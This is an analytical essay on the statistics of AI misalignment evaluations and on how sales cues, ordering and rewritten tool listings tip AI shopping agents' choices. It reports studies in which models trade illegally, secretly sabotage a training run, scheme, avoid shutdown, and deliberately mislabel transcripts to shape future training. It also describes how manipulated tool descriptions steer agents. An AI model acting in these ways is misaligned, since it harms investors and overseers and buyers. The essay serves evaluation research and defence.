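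The seven models came out between December 2024 and August 2025, but newer tests also find large effects. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models on three new dilemmas. In one, an agent monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak and can enter a code to intervene, although its instructions tell it to wait for legal review. The researchers wrote five paraphrases at each of five levels of severity and ran each version 100 times. At a single level of severity, paraphrasing changed how often a model intervened, or took the equivalent action in the other dilemmas, by up to 99 percentage points. A model that did well on one dilemma did not necessarily do well on another.

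### Why more runs of one prompt cannot settle the rate

The four firm-name rates have a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. With 300 runs per name, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of less than 3 points, so nearly all of the variation comes from the names. Libert and colleagues remove the chance variation by subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance, which here leaves a standard deviation of √(21.0² − 2.7²) = 20.8 points.

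Suppose a tester writes K wordings, runs each n times and averages the results. If the wordings are a random sample of those that people might use, then

variance of the average = σ_w²/K + σ_r²/(Kn)

where σ_w is the standard deviation of the true rates across wordings and σ_r² is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single run. More runs per wording shrink only the second term. With the firm-name figures, the formula gives:

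| Wordings | Runs per wording | Total runs | Standard error of the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 21.0 points |
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 20.8 points |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 7.1 points |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 4.6 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.8 points |

Spreading the original 300 runs over 300 wordings cuts the error by almost 90%, while running one wording 100 times as often barely reduces it. These figures are rough because σ_w is estimated from only four names. A tester who also wants to know which wordings are dangerous needs to run each one several times.

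*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) applies the same logic to models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad advice. It treats each prompt, not each answer, as one observation because answers to the same prompt are correlated. Counting 50 answers to one question as 50 independent observations would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

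### Near-tie or large effect of wording?

Odds are a better measure than percentage points of how far a wording pushes a model. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) argue for using odds, since going from 1% to 2% and going from 33% to 50% both roughly double them. Renaming the firm from Meridian to Phoenix multiplies the odds of an illegal trade by ten, a shift of 2.3 in log-odds. If the decision depended on a single token sampled at temperature 0.7, this would be a shift of about 1.6 logits, more than twice the bonus for the first-listed portfolio in Llama 3.1 70B.

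With the name Meridian, trading and refusing are almost tied for Llama, but the wording also has a large effect.

The near-tie account fits the full rewrites less well. A model that made no illegal trades in 300 runs probably has a true rate below 1%. Moving from there to 70% takes a shift of at least 5.4 in log-odds. The 99-point change that Libert and colleagues found implies a shift of more than 6, even after allowing for sampling error. They wrote their dilemmas so that both options were defensible, yet this model strongly preferred opposite options under the two wordings. This may be because wording affects which facts the model takes into account, as option order seemed to do with the flawed research designs in *Tampered ML*.

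Odds also help interpret the results for models that always refused. If a model makes the illegal trade once in 100,000 runs, a change in wording that multiplies the odds by ten raises this to about once in 10,000. A test with 300 runs per wording would almost certainly find no illegal trades with either wording. Consistent refusal therefore shows that a model is far from a tie, but not that wording has no effect on it.

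Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, measured the gap more directly in Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. They gave it choices between losing a goal and doing something harmful to preserve it, and averaged the logit gap between the two answers over different versions of the prompt. Separate scores for the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm explained more than half of the variation in gaps on held-out choices. Adding a fictional story pushed the model towards refusal but largely preserved the ranking of conflicts by risk. A finding about which situations are riskier may therefore survive a change of wording even if the rates of harmful choices change.

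### What zero incidents can show

If the true rate of misconduct is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

So 300 clean runs leave room for a rate of about 1%, for that wording only.

Many published tests are much smaller. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a rerun of two scenarios from 2025, one about blackmail and one about corporate espionage, with no harmful action in 48 responses. The rerun covered 16 combinations of model, scenario and prompting method, with only three responses for each. Three responses with no harmful action are compatible with a true rate of harmful action of up to 63%.

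In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran newer models 20 times each in a scenario where an agent could secretly sabotage an AI training run. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models never did, but with only 20 runs per model, each model's true rate could still be as high as about 14%. Pooling their 200 runs lowers that upper limit to 1.5%, but only for the average rate across the ten models.

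Claude Sonnet 4 made no illegal trades in 10,800 runs, so its average rate over those 36 wordings is probably below 0.03%. But 36 wordings is a small sample, and by the same formula, up to 8% of similar wordings could still lead to illegal trades. In a follow-up, Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* reports that the model also refused in 100 runs of each of 200 rewordings, which lowers this limit to about 1.5%. The 8% and 1.5% limits assume that the tested wordings are a random sample of those that matter.

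A zero does not always mean that the model refused. Jaipersaud and Creager split the rate of harmful actions into two parts:

harmful-action rate = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

In their simulated office, where the model had to discover the conflict by reading emails, low rates of harmful decisions came mostly from runs that never reached a decision. Suppose one run in ten reaches a decision and half of those decisions are harmful. The harmful rate is 5%, but a rewording that leads the agent to the right email every time would raise it to 50% without changing what the agent prefers. Some of the blackmail responses in *Narration-of-Thought* also ended before the model had chosen an action.

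### Refusals that change between runs

Refusals can also change when the wording of a request stays the same. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each request 20 times per model (four temperatures with five seeds each). An LLM judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, so many of the changes were between refusal and partial compliance.

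At temperature zero, the label still changed across the five seeds for 5% to 12% of requests. Rounding on the server probably caused some of these changes, and the judge caused others. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests whose five responses were identical.

The instability was concentrated in borderline requests, as the near-tie account predicts. In Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests about copyrighted material were unstable by Larsen's measure, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen also found that labels were less stable for requests the model complied with more often. This is partly arithmetic, because when a model refuses most requests, a compliant response usually differs from the majority label.

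Temperature can change how often a model trades illegally. Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) ran the insider-trading scenario at several temperatures in *Low Temperature Evaluations*. DeepSeek's rate of illegal trades rose from about 3% at temperature zero to about 50% at 0.5, while Mistral's fell from a high level. The rates for Claude and GPT models stayed near zero. A laboratory that tests at temperature zero for repeatability could therefore badly underestimate how often DeepSeek trades illegally at the settings people use.

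### How testers vary their scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, independently varying 12 features over 628,653 runs. Six features could give the AI a strategic reason to misbehave, such as a threat to replace it. The other six included irrelevant filler text and the date. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed the odds of misconduct, and found that the two groups explained the models' behaviour about equally well.

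Some effects were fairly consistent. Giving the model a goal, or a conflict between its goal and people's goals, increased misconduct in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect. Renaming the tag in which the model wrote its reasoning had very little effect on average. Filler text increased misconduct in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in scenarios that combined different research goals, tasks, levels of autonomy and threats of replacement. It found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to help. Because the scenarios varied, this result is more informative than finding no sabotage with one prompt. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that it still does not rule out a model that sabotages research only when it is confident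 it won't be caught.

Changes to the facts or instructions should affect behaviour, so a large effect is not necessarily a sign of instability. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a test in which models could avoid being shut down while answering questions. Telling them to comply with shutdown reduced avoidance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. In an Alignment Forum post, Elstner reports that removing a single tool, which changes what the agent can do, cut one rate of scheming (secretly pursuing a harmful goal) from 59% to 7%.

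Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and changed a sentence about the consequences of the labels. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases when the correct label would have trained future models not to refuse, but in 3.3% when the wrong label would have had that effect. This is a shift of about 4.4 in log-odds, nearly twice the firm-name effect in Llama.

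To attribute such a shift to the new facts, a tester needs to know how much neutral rewordings change the same model's choices. Otherwise, the tester could mistake an effect of wording for an effect of motive. Libert and colleagues cite a 2025 blackmail test in which calling the agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name had a larger effect than removing its explicit goal conflict.

### Choosing prompts by their results

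If wording can move a rate this far, a researcher can largely determine the result by choosing the wording. Suppose the log-odds for other firm names vary as much as they do among the four in the table. A researcher who tries ten names on Llama would then typically report about 92% if they reported only the highest rate, and about 30% if they reported only the lowest.

Researchers often have to search for misconduct because it is rare. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misconduct in their first scenarios and revised the scenarios until some appeared. This approach can show that misconduct is possible, but it can distort conclusions about causes. Suppose a researcher adjusts a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat. The rate of misbehavior will probably fall even if the threat had no special importance, because the researcher selected the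 other details for producing misbehavior when the threat was present. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their changes on random combinations of features and random models.

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave agents a long-term goal and a light hint to pursue it, and kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed. They later removed the goal or the hint from the 400 scenarios kept, and concluded that explicit goals were the strongest driver of scheming. That may be right, but keeping only scenarios that had produced scheming could have exaggerated the effect. The scheming rate on these scenarios is also a poor measure of how often agents scheme in ordinary work.

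Nadaf cites the study that introduced emergent misalignment as an example of how much the selection of questions can matter. A model in that study gave harmful answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

The published insider-trading prompt also seems unrepresentative. In Aithos' follow-up, Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade in over 85% of runs with the original text and Qwen 3 did so in 31%, but both almost never did with much shorter versions. Aithos suspects that the text had entered the models' training data and taught them the behaviour. But Claude Haiku 3 also made the trade more often with the original and versions of similar length, although its training data should not have included the text. A simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern is that researchers usually publish scenarios that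 produced the behaviour they were testing for.

Selection can also make models look safer. A developer could report only wordings that produce refusals, or train a model on a published test until it passes. Even a search done in good faith can make models look safer if it focuses on others. Lynch and colleagues developed their sabotage scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn that low rates in other models may only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that would affect them.

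### What an unstable rate says about a model

An unstable rate is poor evidence of a fixed disposition. It would be misleading to say that Llama 3.3 is 77% inclined to trade on inside information when a new firm name can change the figure to 43% or 88%. Libert and colleagues conclude that agents like these are "not currently the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply". This seems too strong, because Claude Sonnet 4 refused under every wording in both insider-trading tests, and the average over many wordings is meaningful even for an unstable model. The newer dilemmas also had two defensible options, so an inconsistent choice between them is less clearly a failure of alignment than an illegal trade.

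Misconduct that depends on a prompt's wording can still harm investors, because a firm typically writes one prompt and uses it for thousands of decisions. If that prompt leads to illegal trades 88% of the time, a lower average across other wordings does not reduce those investors' losses.

Dangerous wordings can also be easy to miss. Suppose 1% of ordinary wordings lead to illegal trades in 80% of runs and the rest never do. The average rate is only 0.8%, and a test of 20 random wordings has an 82% chance of missing every dangerous one. The harm would be concentrated in the few firms that used those wordings, whose agents would trade illegally most of the time.

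Refusals that vary between runs are a risk because a user can ask again. Larsen found at least one fully compliant answer for about 13% of request-model combinations. For half of these, the expected number of attempts before the model complied was two or fewer.

### Does training for consistency help?

Consistency training teaches a model to respond similarly to different versions of a prompt, or across repeated samples, usually without human-written answers. Whether this removes borderline misconduct depends on which response the model learns to repeat. Llama 3.3 makes the illegal trade in 65% of runs, averaged over the four firm names, so training it to give its most common response would reinforce the misconduct. The misconduct would be removed if the model were instead trained to respond as it does to a prompt wording that leads it to refuse.

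Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. These included models that cheated on task scoring (reward hacking) and models that agreed with users' wrong answers (sycophancy). They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table shows the average change in misconduct for two methods that teach a model to respond to a prompt containing a biasing cue as it would without the cue.

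| Type of misconduct | Matching internal activations | Matching the written response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses brittle misconduct, which changes easily between versions of a prompt, and strengthens misconduct that is already stable. They found that a small and a large model's responses to the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models instead of measuring how often one model flips.

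Consistency may not be the main cause of the improvements either. Simply training models on one of their own answers per prompt reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and left sycophancy almost unchanged. The effect of consistency training also depended on the starting model. In tests on Llama 3.1, it raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in base models but had almost no net effect in instruction-tuned ones. Earlier studies found that it reduced sycophancy in ordinary models, whose responses without the cue were usually honest and therefore worth copying.

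Africa and Mani did not test scheming, and misconduct that researchers induce may differ from misconduct that arises on its own. Still, their results give good reason to repeat safety tests after consistency training. If the training taught Llama to make the illegal trade regardless of the firm's name, the model would appear to have improved on a test that counted only flips.

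## How sellers and attackers can tip near-tied choices

A seller who wants shopping agents to pick the Aeris headphones can improve them, cut their price or change the listing. Changing the listing is usually the cheapest option, but a small change wins sales only where the agent's choice was already close.

### How many choices a nudge can switch

A nudge is a change in presentation that makes an option more attractive without changing the option itself, such as a badge, a better slot or an extra sentence. Like the position bonus, a nudge worth b switches a choice only if the rival leads by less than b:

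share of choices switched = share in which the rival leads by less than b

Suppose a million agents each compare the Aeris with a rival at $130. The rival always leads, by amounts spread evenly from 0 to 20% of the price. A nudge worth 5% of the price switches the quarter of choices where the lead is below 5%, which adds 250,000 sales worth $32.5 million. If the Aeris had already led in half of the comparisons, the nudge would switch only 12.5% of the million choices, because it can't add sales that the seller already has.

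The number of choices a nudge switches depends on how many are nearly tied. If rivals' leads were spread evenly from 0 to 50%, a nudge worth 5% would switch 10% of choices. If 40% of rivals led by less than 1%, as might happen with phone cases, a nudge worth only 1% would switch 40%. Random sampling makes the switching point less sharp but doesn't change the general pattern.

A 5% price cut would win the same 250,000 sales but cost the seller $6.50 on each, while adding a sentence costs almost nothing. By the agent's own values, each buyer whose agent switches loses an average of $3.25, or 2.5% of the price, while the seller gains a $130 sale. Sellers therefore have much more reason to tip near-ties than buyers have to prevent it. The seller's gain lasts until the rival adds an equally strong nudge, which restores the original choices.

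### Measuring a nudge in money

To use this formula, a seller or an auditor has to know b. Buecheler and colleagues measured it in an audit published in October 2026. They used six matched pairs of headphones, including the Aeris and the Voltic, and six of coffee machines. They added a sales cue, a single sentence, to one card and raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above its rival's. The cue's price-equivalent is the premium at which the model chooses the product half the time:

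price-equivalent = smallest premium g at which S(g) ≤ ½

S(g) is the share of choices going to the product with the cue, averaged over the product pairs and both orders. Each product in a pair carried the cue equally often and appeared first equally often, with 24 runs per pair and price. The main audit covers 113,472 trials on seven models at temperature 0.7.

The most detailed results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that the researchers tested in July 2026. When headphones were equally priced, the model chose the pair favored by the cue at least 95% of the time in each of six cue conditions, but the price difference equivalent to each cue ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

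| Sentence on the card | Price-equivalent | On $130 headphones |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | $2 |
| Each unit has a printed serial number | 2.0% | $3 |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers (rival's card has a neutral sentence of similar length) | 10.6% | $14 |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | $17 |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | $26 |
| The #1 best-selling model, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | $28 |

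Two matched products at the same price are almost exactly tied, so even a cue worth 2% decides the choice nearly every time. A test at equal prices can therefore show that a cue tips ties, but not how large a lead it can overcome. If rivals' leads were spread evenly from 0 to 20%, the stock sentence would switch 8% of choices and the strongest best-seller claim would switch all of them.

The test at equal prices can rank cues in the wrong order. The sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" won only 72% of choices at equal prices but had a price-equivalent of 22.3%. GPT-4o's choices responded much less to price when the cards included this sentence and its counterpart about returns. A cue can therefore change how much price matters as well as add a fixed bonus, so the formula with a constant b is only an approximation.

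If a cue adds a fixed bonus, the price difference it can offset equals its effect on the model's choices divided by the model's sensitivity to price. Comparing models therefore requires a control without cues to measure that sensitivity. The last column below shows how often each model chose the more expensive of two identical products when their prices differed by 10%.

| Model | Best seller, 10,000 customers | Best seller, 100,000 customers | Audio experts | Chose the pricier identical product |
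|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0% |
| Jev | 2.0% | 15.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Nova Micro | above 110% | above 110% | 1.9% | 44% |

Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, kept choosing the best-seller even when it cost more than twice as much as its rival, mainly because the model hardly responded to price. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the product with the expert recommendation in 75% of trials when prices were equal, but a 1.6% higher price was enough to offset the recommendation's effect.

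These figures are rough. For the claim about 10,000 customers, GPT-4o's price-equivalent was 10% for one pair of headphones and more than 26% for another. Rewording the question to the model changed the measured effect of some strong cues by up to 8 percentage points.

### When a half share does not mean indifference

GPT-4o chose the first-listed product in 56.3% of trials across all the headphone cues, and in about 65% when the cue was worth little. Buecheler and colleagues balanced the order, so this bias did not favour the product with the cue. But when the order is balanced, a model that chooses only by position picks each product half the time at any price, which looks like indifference. Llama 3.1 8B came close to this, choosing the first product in about 97% of trials, and they excluded it from their comparisons between models.

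GPT-4o's response to the stock sentence shows a milder version of the problem. The model chose a product with this sentence at least half the time up to a price premium of 6.1% when the product came first, but only up to 0.9% when it came second. The combined figure of 1.6% applies to a shop that shows both orders equally often, and is too low for a seller who always has the first slot.

Averaging over products can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.6's combined price-equivalent for the claim about 10,000 customers was 1.8%, but the median across the six pairs was 10%. A model can choose an option half the time overall because it strongly prefers that option in some pairs and strongly prefers the alternative in others, even if no pair is near its indifference point.

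### Is following a cue a mistake?

A sales claim can carry real information, so a high price-equivalent doesn't prove that the agent is irrational. GPT-4o gave more weight to relevant claims. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% on headphones but 1.9% on a coffee machine, where "Recommended by coffee experts" was worth 21.6%.

The number of customers may matter for a similar reason. A claim of over 1,000 customers was worth 1.3%, compared with 12.9% for the claim of over 10,000. The Aeris card already lists 4,400 ratings, so a shopper learns almost nothing new from the smaller number. This would explain only part of the difference, because the second sentence also calls the product a best-seller.

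The sentence about the serial number is better evidence of bias, since it gives a shopper no reason to pay 2% more. Even relevant claims are weak evidence about a product if nobody checks them. The researchers treated every cue as true, but a real seller could lie about having 100,000 customers.

### Experiments in simulated shops

Two other experiments used more realistic shops. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* showed a page of eight products in two rows to three 2025 models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges, then fitted a conditional logit model to the agents' choices.

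An "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" tag lowered it to 8% or 9%. In the fitted model, the price increase that would cancel a badge is

exp(β(badge) / |β(price)|) − 1

where each β measures how strongly a feature affects choice, with price entering as a logarithm. For Claude Sonnet 4, this is exp(1.060/1.623) − 1, or 92%. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top was worth roughly a doubling of its price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only 17% with Gemini.

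These figures are much larger than the 1.2% that the first slot was worth to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the headphone audit. The models and layouts differ, but price also mattered less in the choice among eight products. Those products differed in brand and quality, and a 10% price rise cut a typical product's sales by only about 14% to 19%. With two identical headphones, a 2% price rise on one made Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose the cheaper one in 92% of trials. How much money a nudge is worth therefore depends on what else differs between the products.

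*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* also tested product descriptions rewritten by another language model, one product at a time, using the rivals' sales figures but no invented features. The rewrites made no significant difference in 75% of the combinations of product category and shopping model. In the rest, the gains were large, up to 23.6 percentage points for a phone cover. This pattern fits the yield formula, which predicts large gains only where many choices are close, but the study didn't measure how close the choices were.

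Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested the near-tie account more directly. They ran 17 models from 2024 and 2025 in a simulated web shop, where the agent read two product pages and put one product in the cart. One page sometimes included a nudge, such as a best-seller claim. The table shows how many percentage points the nudge added to a product's chance of being chosen.

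| Model | Original pairs | Pairs with equal ratings | Same pairs with equal prices too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13 | 22 | 53 |
| o3 | 8 | 19 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 | 44 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 24 | 44 | 42 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The comparison between the last two columns is the cleanest because they use the same products. Making the prices equal increased the effect of the nudge in 16 of the 17 models. The effect of order also grew in some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first-viewed product 2 points less often than the second in the original pairs, and 47 points less often when ratings and prices were equal.

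### Tipping a tie or overpowering a preference

Many small disturbances can tip a near-tied choice but would not change a clear preference. The expert recommendation overrode a clear preference in GPT-4o. Without it, GPT-4o clearly preferred the cheaper of two identical headphones, choosing the more expensive one in only 1% of trials when the prices differed by 10%. With the recommendation on the more expensive product's card, GPT-4o chose that product at least half the time up to a premium of almost 20%.

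A seller who tips only near-ties costs each buyer little. But if a cue is worth 20% of the price to the agent, a seller could use it to charge up to $26 more for $130 headphones that are otherwise the same. A tie-breaking rule would not prevent this, because the agent would not treat the options as tied.

The web-shop results are less clear on this point. Claude Sonnet 4's 37-point effect in the original pairs shows that nudges can work when the products differ, but some of those pairs may have been close. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first-viewed product about 90 points more often than the second, whether or not the ratings and prices were equal, so it showed little sign of a preference for a nudge to overcome.

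### Are agents easier to nudge than people?

Cherep and colleagues also had 30 people choose between the original pairs in the web shop. The nudges made these people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose a product. On the same pairs, the nudges affected eight of the 17 models more than they affected people, and the other nine less. The people did not see the pairs with equal ratings and prices, so it is unclear whether they would also have become easier to nudge. The paper's conclusion that agents are generally more susceptible than people therefore seems too strong for nudges, although it fits the results for ratings better.

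Cherep was also lead author of *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), which compared 14 models with people in a game. Players paid to reveal the contents of several baskets and then chose one. People chose a particular basket 51% of the time without a nudge and 88% of the time when it was the default. Some models, including GPT-4o and o3 Mini, chose the default every time. When the game suggested a random basket at the start, people chose it 35% of the time, and eight of the models did so significantly more often.

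The reasoning models GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly from people in how they responded to defaults, suggestions or highlighted information. They may still be easy to nudge, since people took the default 88% of the time.

Following these nudges was often sensible. The default was the basket with the most prizes, and people earned more when the game offered a default. Even the random suggestion revealed one of the basket's high values for free. But a model that accepts every default can't be checking whether each one is good.

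More reasoning sometimes helped. GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time with minimal reasoning, but with medium effort it took the default less often than people did. Low effort cost about 30 times as much as minimal reasoning, and medium effort about 100 times as much. But Gemini 2.5 Pro followed misleading highlighting more often with medium effort than with low.

In newer models, the effect of reasoning seems to depend on the nudge. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026), six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between pairs of groceries in a simulated shop. Across 21,600 choices, high reasoning effort lowered the estimated chance of keeping a preselected product from 92% to 86%, but raised the estimated chance of choosing a product that other shoppers had preferred, from 96% to 98%.

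Individual results differed widely from the averages. High reasoning effort cut how often Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted the preselected product from 84% to 48%, which is about chance, but raised how often GPT-5.4-mini followed other shoppers' choices from 91% to 99%. Other shoppers' choices may be real evidence of quality, whereas preselection is weak evidence, so more reasoning may help a model ignore uninformative cues while making it rely more on cues that appear informative, including false ones.

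### Manipulated tool listings

Agents also choose between software tools, such as competing weather services, by reading the name and description that each provider writes. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a provider could exploit this. They took ten tasks with five suitable tools each, and had a language model repeatedly revise one tool's listing and keep the version that agents chose most often. They left the tool itself unchanged and shuffled the order of the tools.

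Each tool received about 20% of the choices before manipulation, which raised the target's average share to 82% for DeepSeek Chat, 74% for gpt-oss-20b and 34% for Llama 3.1 8B. Keeping the best of several rounds inflates such figures slightly, which could explain part of Llama's increase but not DeepSeek's.

All five tools could do the job, so these results are evidence about near-ties. They don't show whether a provider could use the same manipulation to sell agents a clearly worse tool. Even when the tools are equally good, the manipulation takes revenue from honest providers, and an attacker could use it to steer agents to a harmful tool.

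Sneh and colleagues also tested two defences. In the first, the agent's model rewrote every description in neutral language, which reduced the target's share from 82% to 49% for DeepSeek, but only from 74% to 63% for gpt-oss-20b. This may have been only partly effective because it left the tools' names unchanged, among other possible reasons. When the attacker tuned the listing against the defended agent, the shares rose to 60% and 68%. The second defence, a filter for unusual text, worked poorly because the manipulated descriptions read like ordinary ones. They were typically longer, though, and combining length with the filter's score distinguished them from ordinary descriptions better.

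Many everyday nudges are not attacks. Cherep told Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, that developers may be able to detect and remove attacks, but that nudges "will always exist". An agent therefore needs a way to handle close choices that doesn't depend on identifying an attacker.

### Randomizing the order

If the agent shuffles the options before comparing them, no seller can buy the favoured slot. The agent has to do this itself, because a shop that sells its best slots has little reason to. Telling the model to ignore position is a poor substitute, because it barely reduced the effect in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*.

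Shuffling the options makes the outcome fairer to sellers but doesn't improve any single purchase, since position still decides close choices. Comparing the options in both orders and averaging the results helps the buyer more, but takes twice as many comparisons. Neither method removes the effect of badges or sales claims, as the tool experiment shows.

### Hiding the seller's text

An agent could compare only verified prices, ratings and specifications. This would block cues such as the best-seller claim but also hide useful details, such as whether headphones are comfortable with glasses. Sellers would then have more reason to manipulate the remaining fields, for example by buying fake ratings.

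Converting listings to a structured format without removing the sales text is not enough to stop sellers from tipping an agent's choice. When the three models in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* received the products as a plain data list, position and the "Overall Pick" badge still had large effects on their choices. Buecheler and colleagues found that passing Jev the product cards as structured data increased the effect of the claim about 10,000 customers from the equivalent of a 2.0% price difference to 10.8%.

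Neutral rewriting keeps more of the information, but the rewriter's wording can also tip a choice. In the same audit, twelve truthful rewrites of one listing, with the same facts and sales claims, had price-equivalents from 2.3% to 8.0% with GPT-4o. Using the same template for every product should reduce this effect.

### Fixed rules for breaking ties

A rule such as "if two products are nearly equal, take the cheaper one" makes the agent's choices consistent, but sellers who know the rule can exploit it. A seller can win every tie by pricing its product one cent below its rival's. If the agent instead breaks ties alphabetically, a seller can rename its product so that it comes first.

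The price rule at least gives buyers a lower price, but sellers can exploit the definition of a tie. Suppose an agent treats products as tied if their overall values differ by less than 5% of the price. A seller of $130 headphones could switch to cheaper parts that make them worse by 4% of the price, or about $5, cut the price by one cent and still win every sale. Lowering the threshold to 1% would limit the buyer's loss to about $1.30 per sale.

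A private random draw is harder to exploit, because no seller can arrange to win it every time, but a seller can still raise its odds by listing a product more than once. If the Voltic's maker lists the same headphones under three names against one Aeris, a draw among the four listings gives the maker 75% of the sales. Drawing a seller first and then one of that seller's products prevents this, unless the maker also sets up several shops. The draw also has to use random numbers that sellers can't predict.

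These rules apply only if the agent recognizes a near-tie. It can't do so reliably from a single choice, and a strong cue may hide the tie by making one product look much better.

### Asking the user

A near-tie sometimes means that the agent doesn't know what the user cares about. In the web-shop experiment, Cherep and colleagues gave six models a short statement of the user's preferences. The models followed expert recommendations almost every time when told that the user valued them highly, and the effect of the recommendations nearly disappeared when the models were told that the user did not trust them.

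Asking the user is the most promising defence, because the answer can settle the choice by what the user wants. But the models tended to follow the stated preference and neglect everything else. An agent told only "I'm on a tight budget" might buy poor headphones to save a dollar. The agent should therefore also ask how much the user would give up, for example how many dollars they would pay for an extra ten hours of battery life.

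Asking also takes the user's time. If gaps range evenly from 0 to 20% of the price and the agent asks whenever the gap is below 5%, it will interrupt a quarter of purchases. It would take less of the user's time if it asked about lasting preferences once, and about individual purchases only when they are expensive or hard to reverse.

The agent can also nudge the user by how it asks. People in the basket game took the default 88% of the time, so an agent that presents the Aeris as its preselected choice may pass the seller's influence on to the user. It would do better to show both products without a default and say that it found little difference between them.
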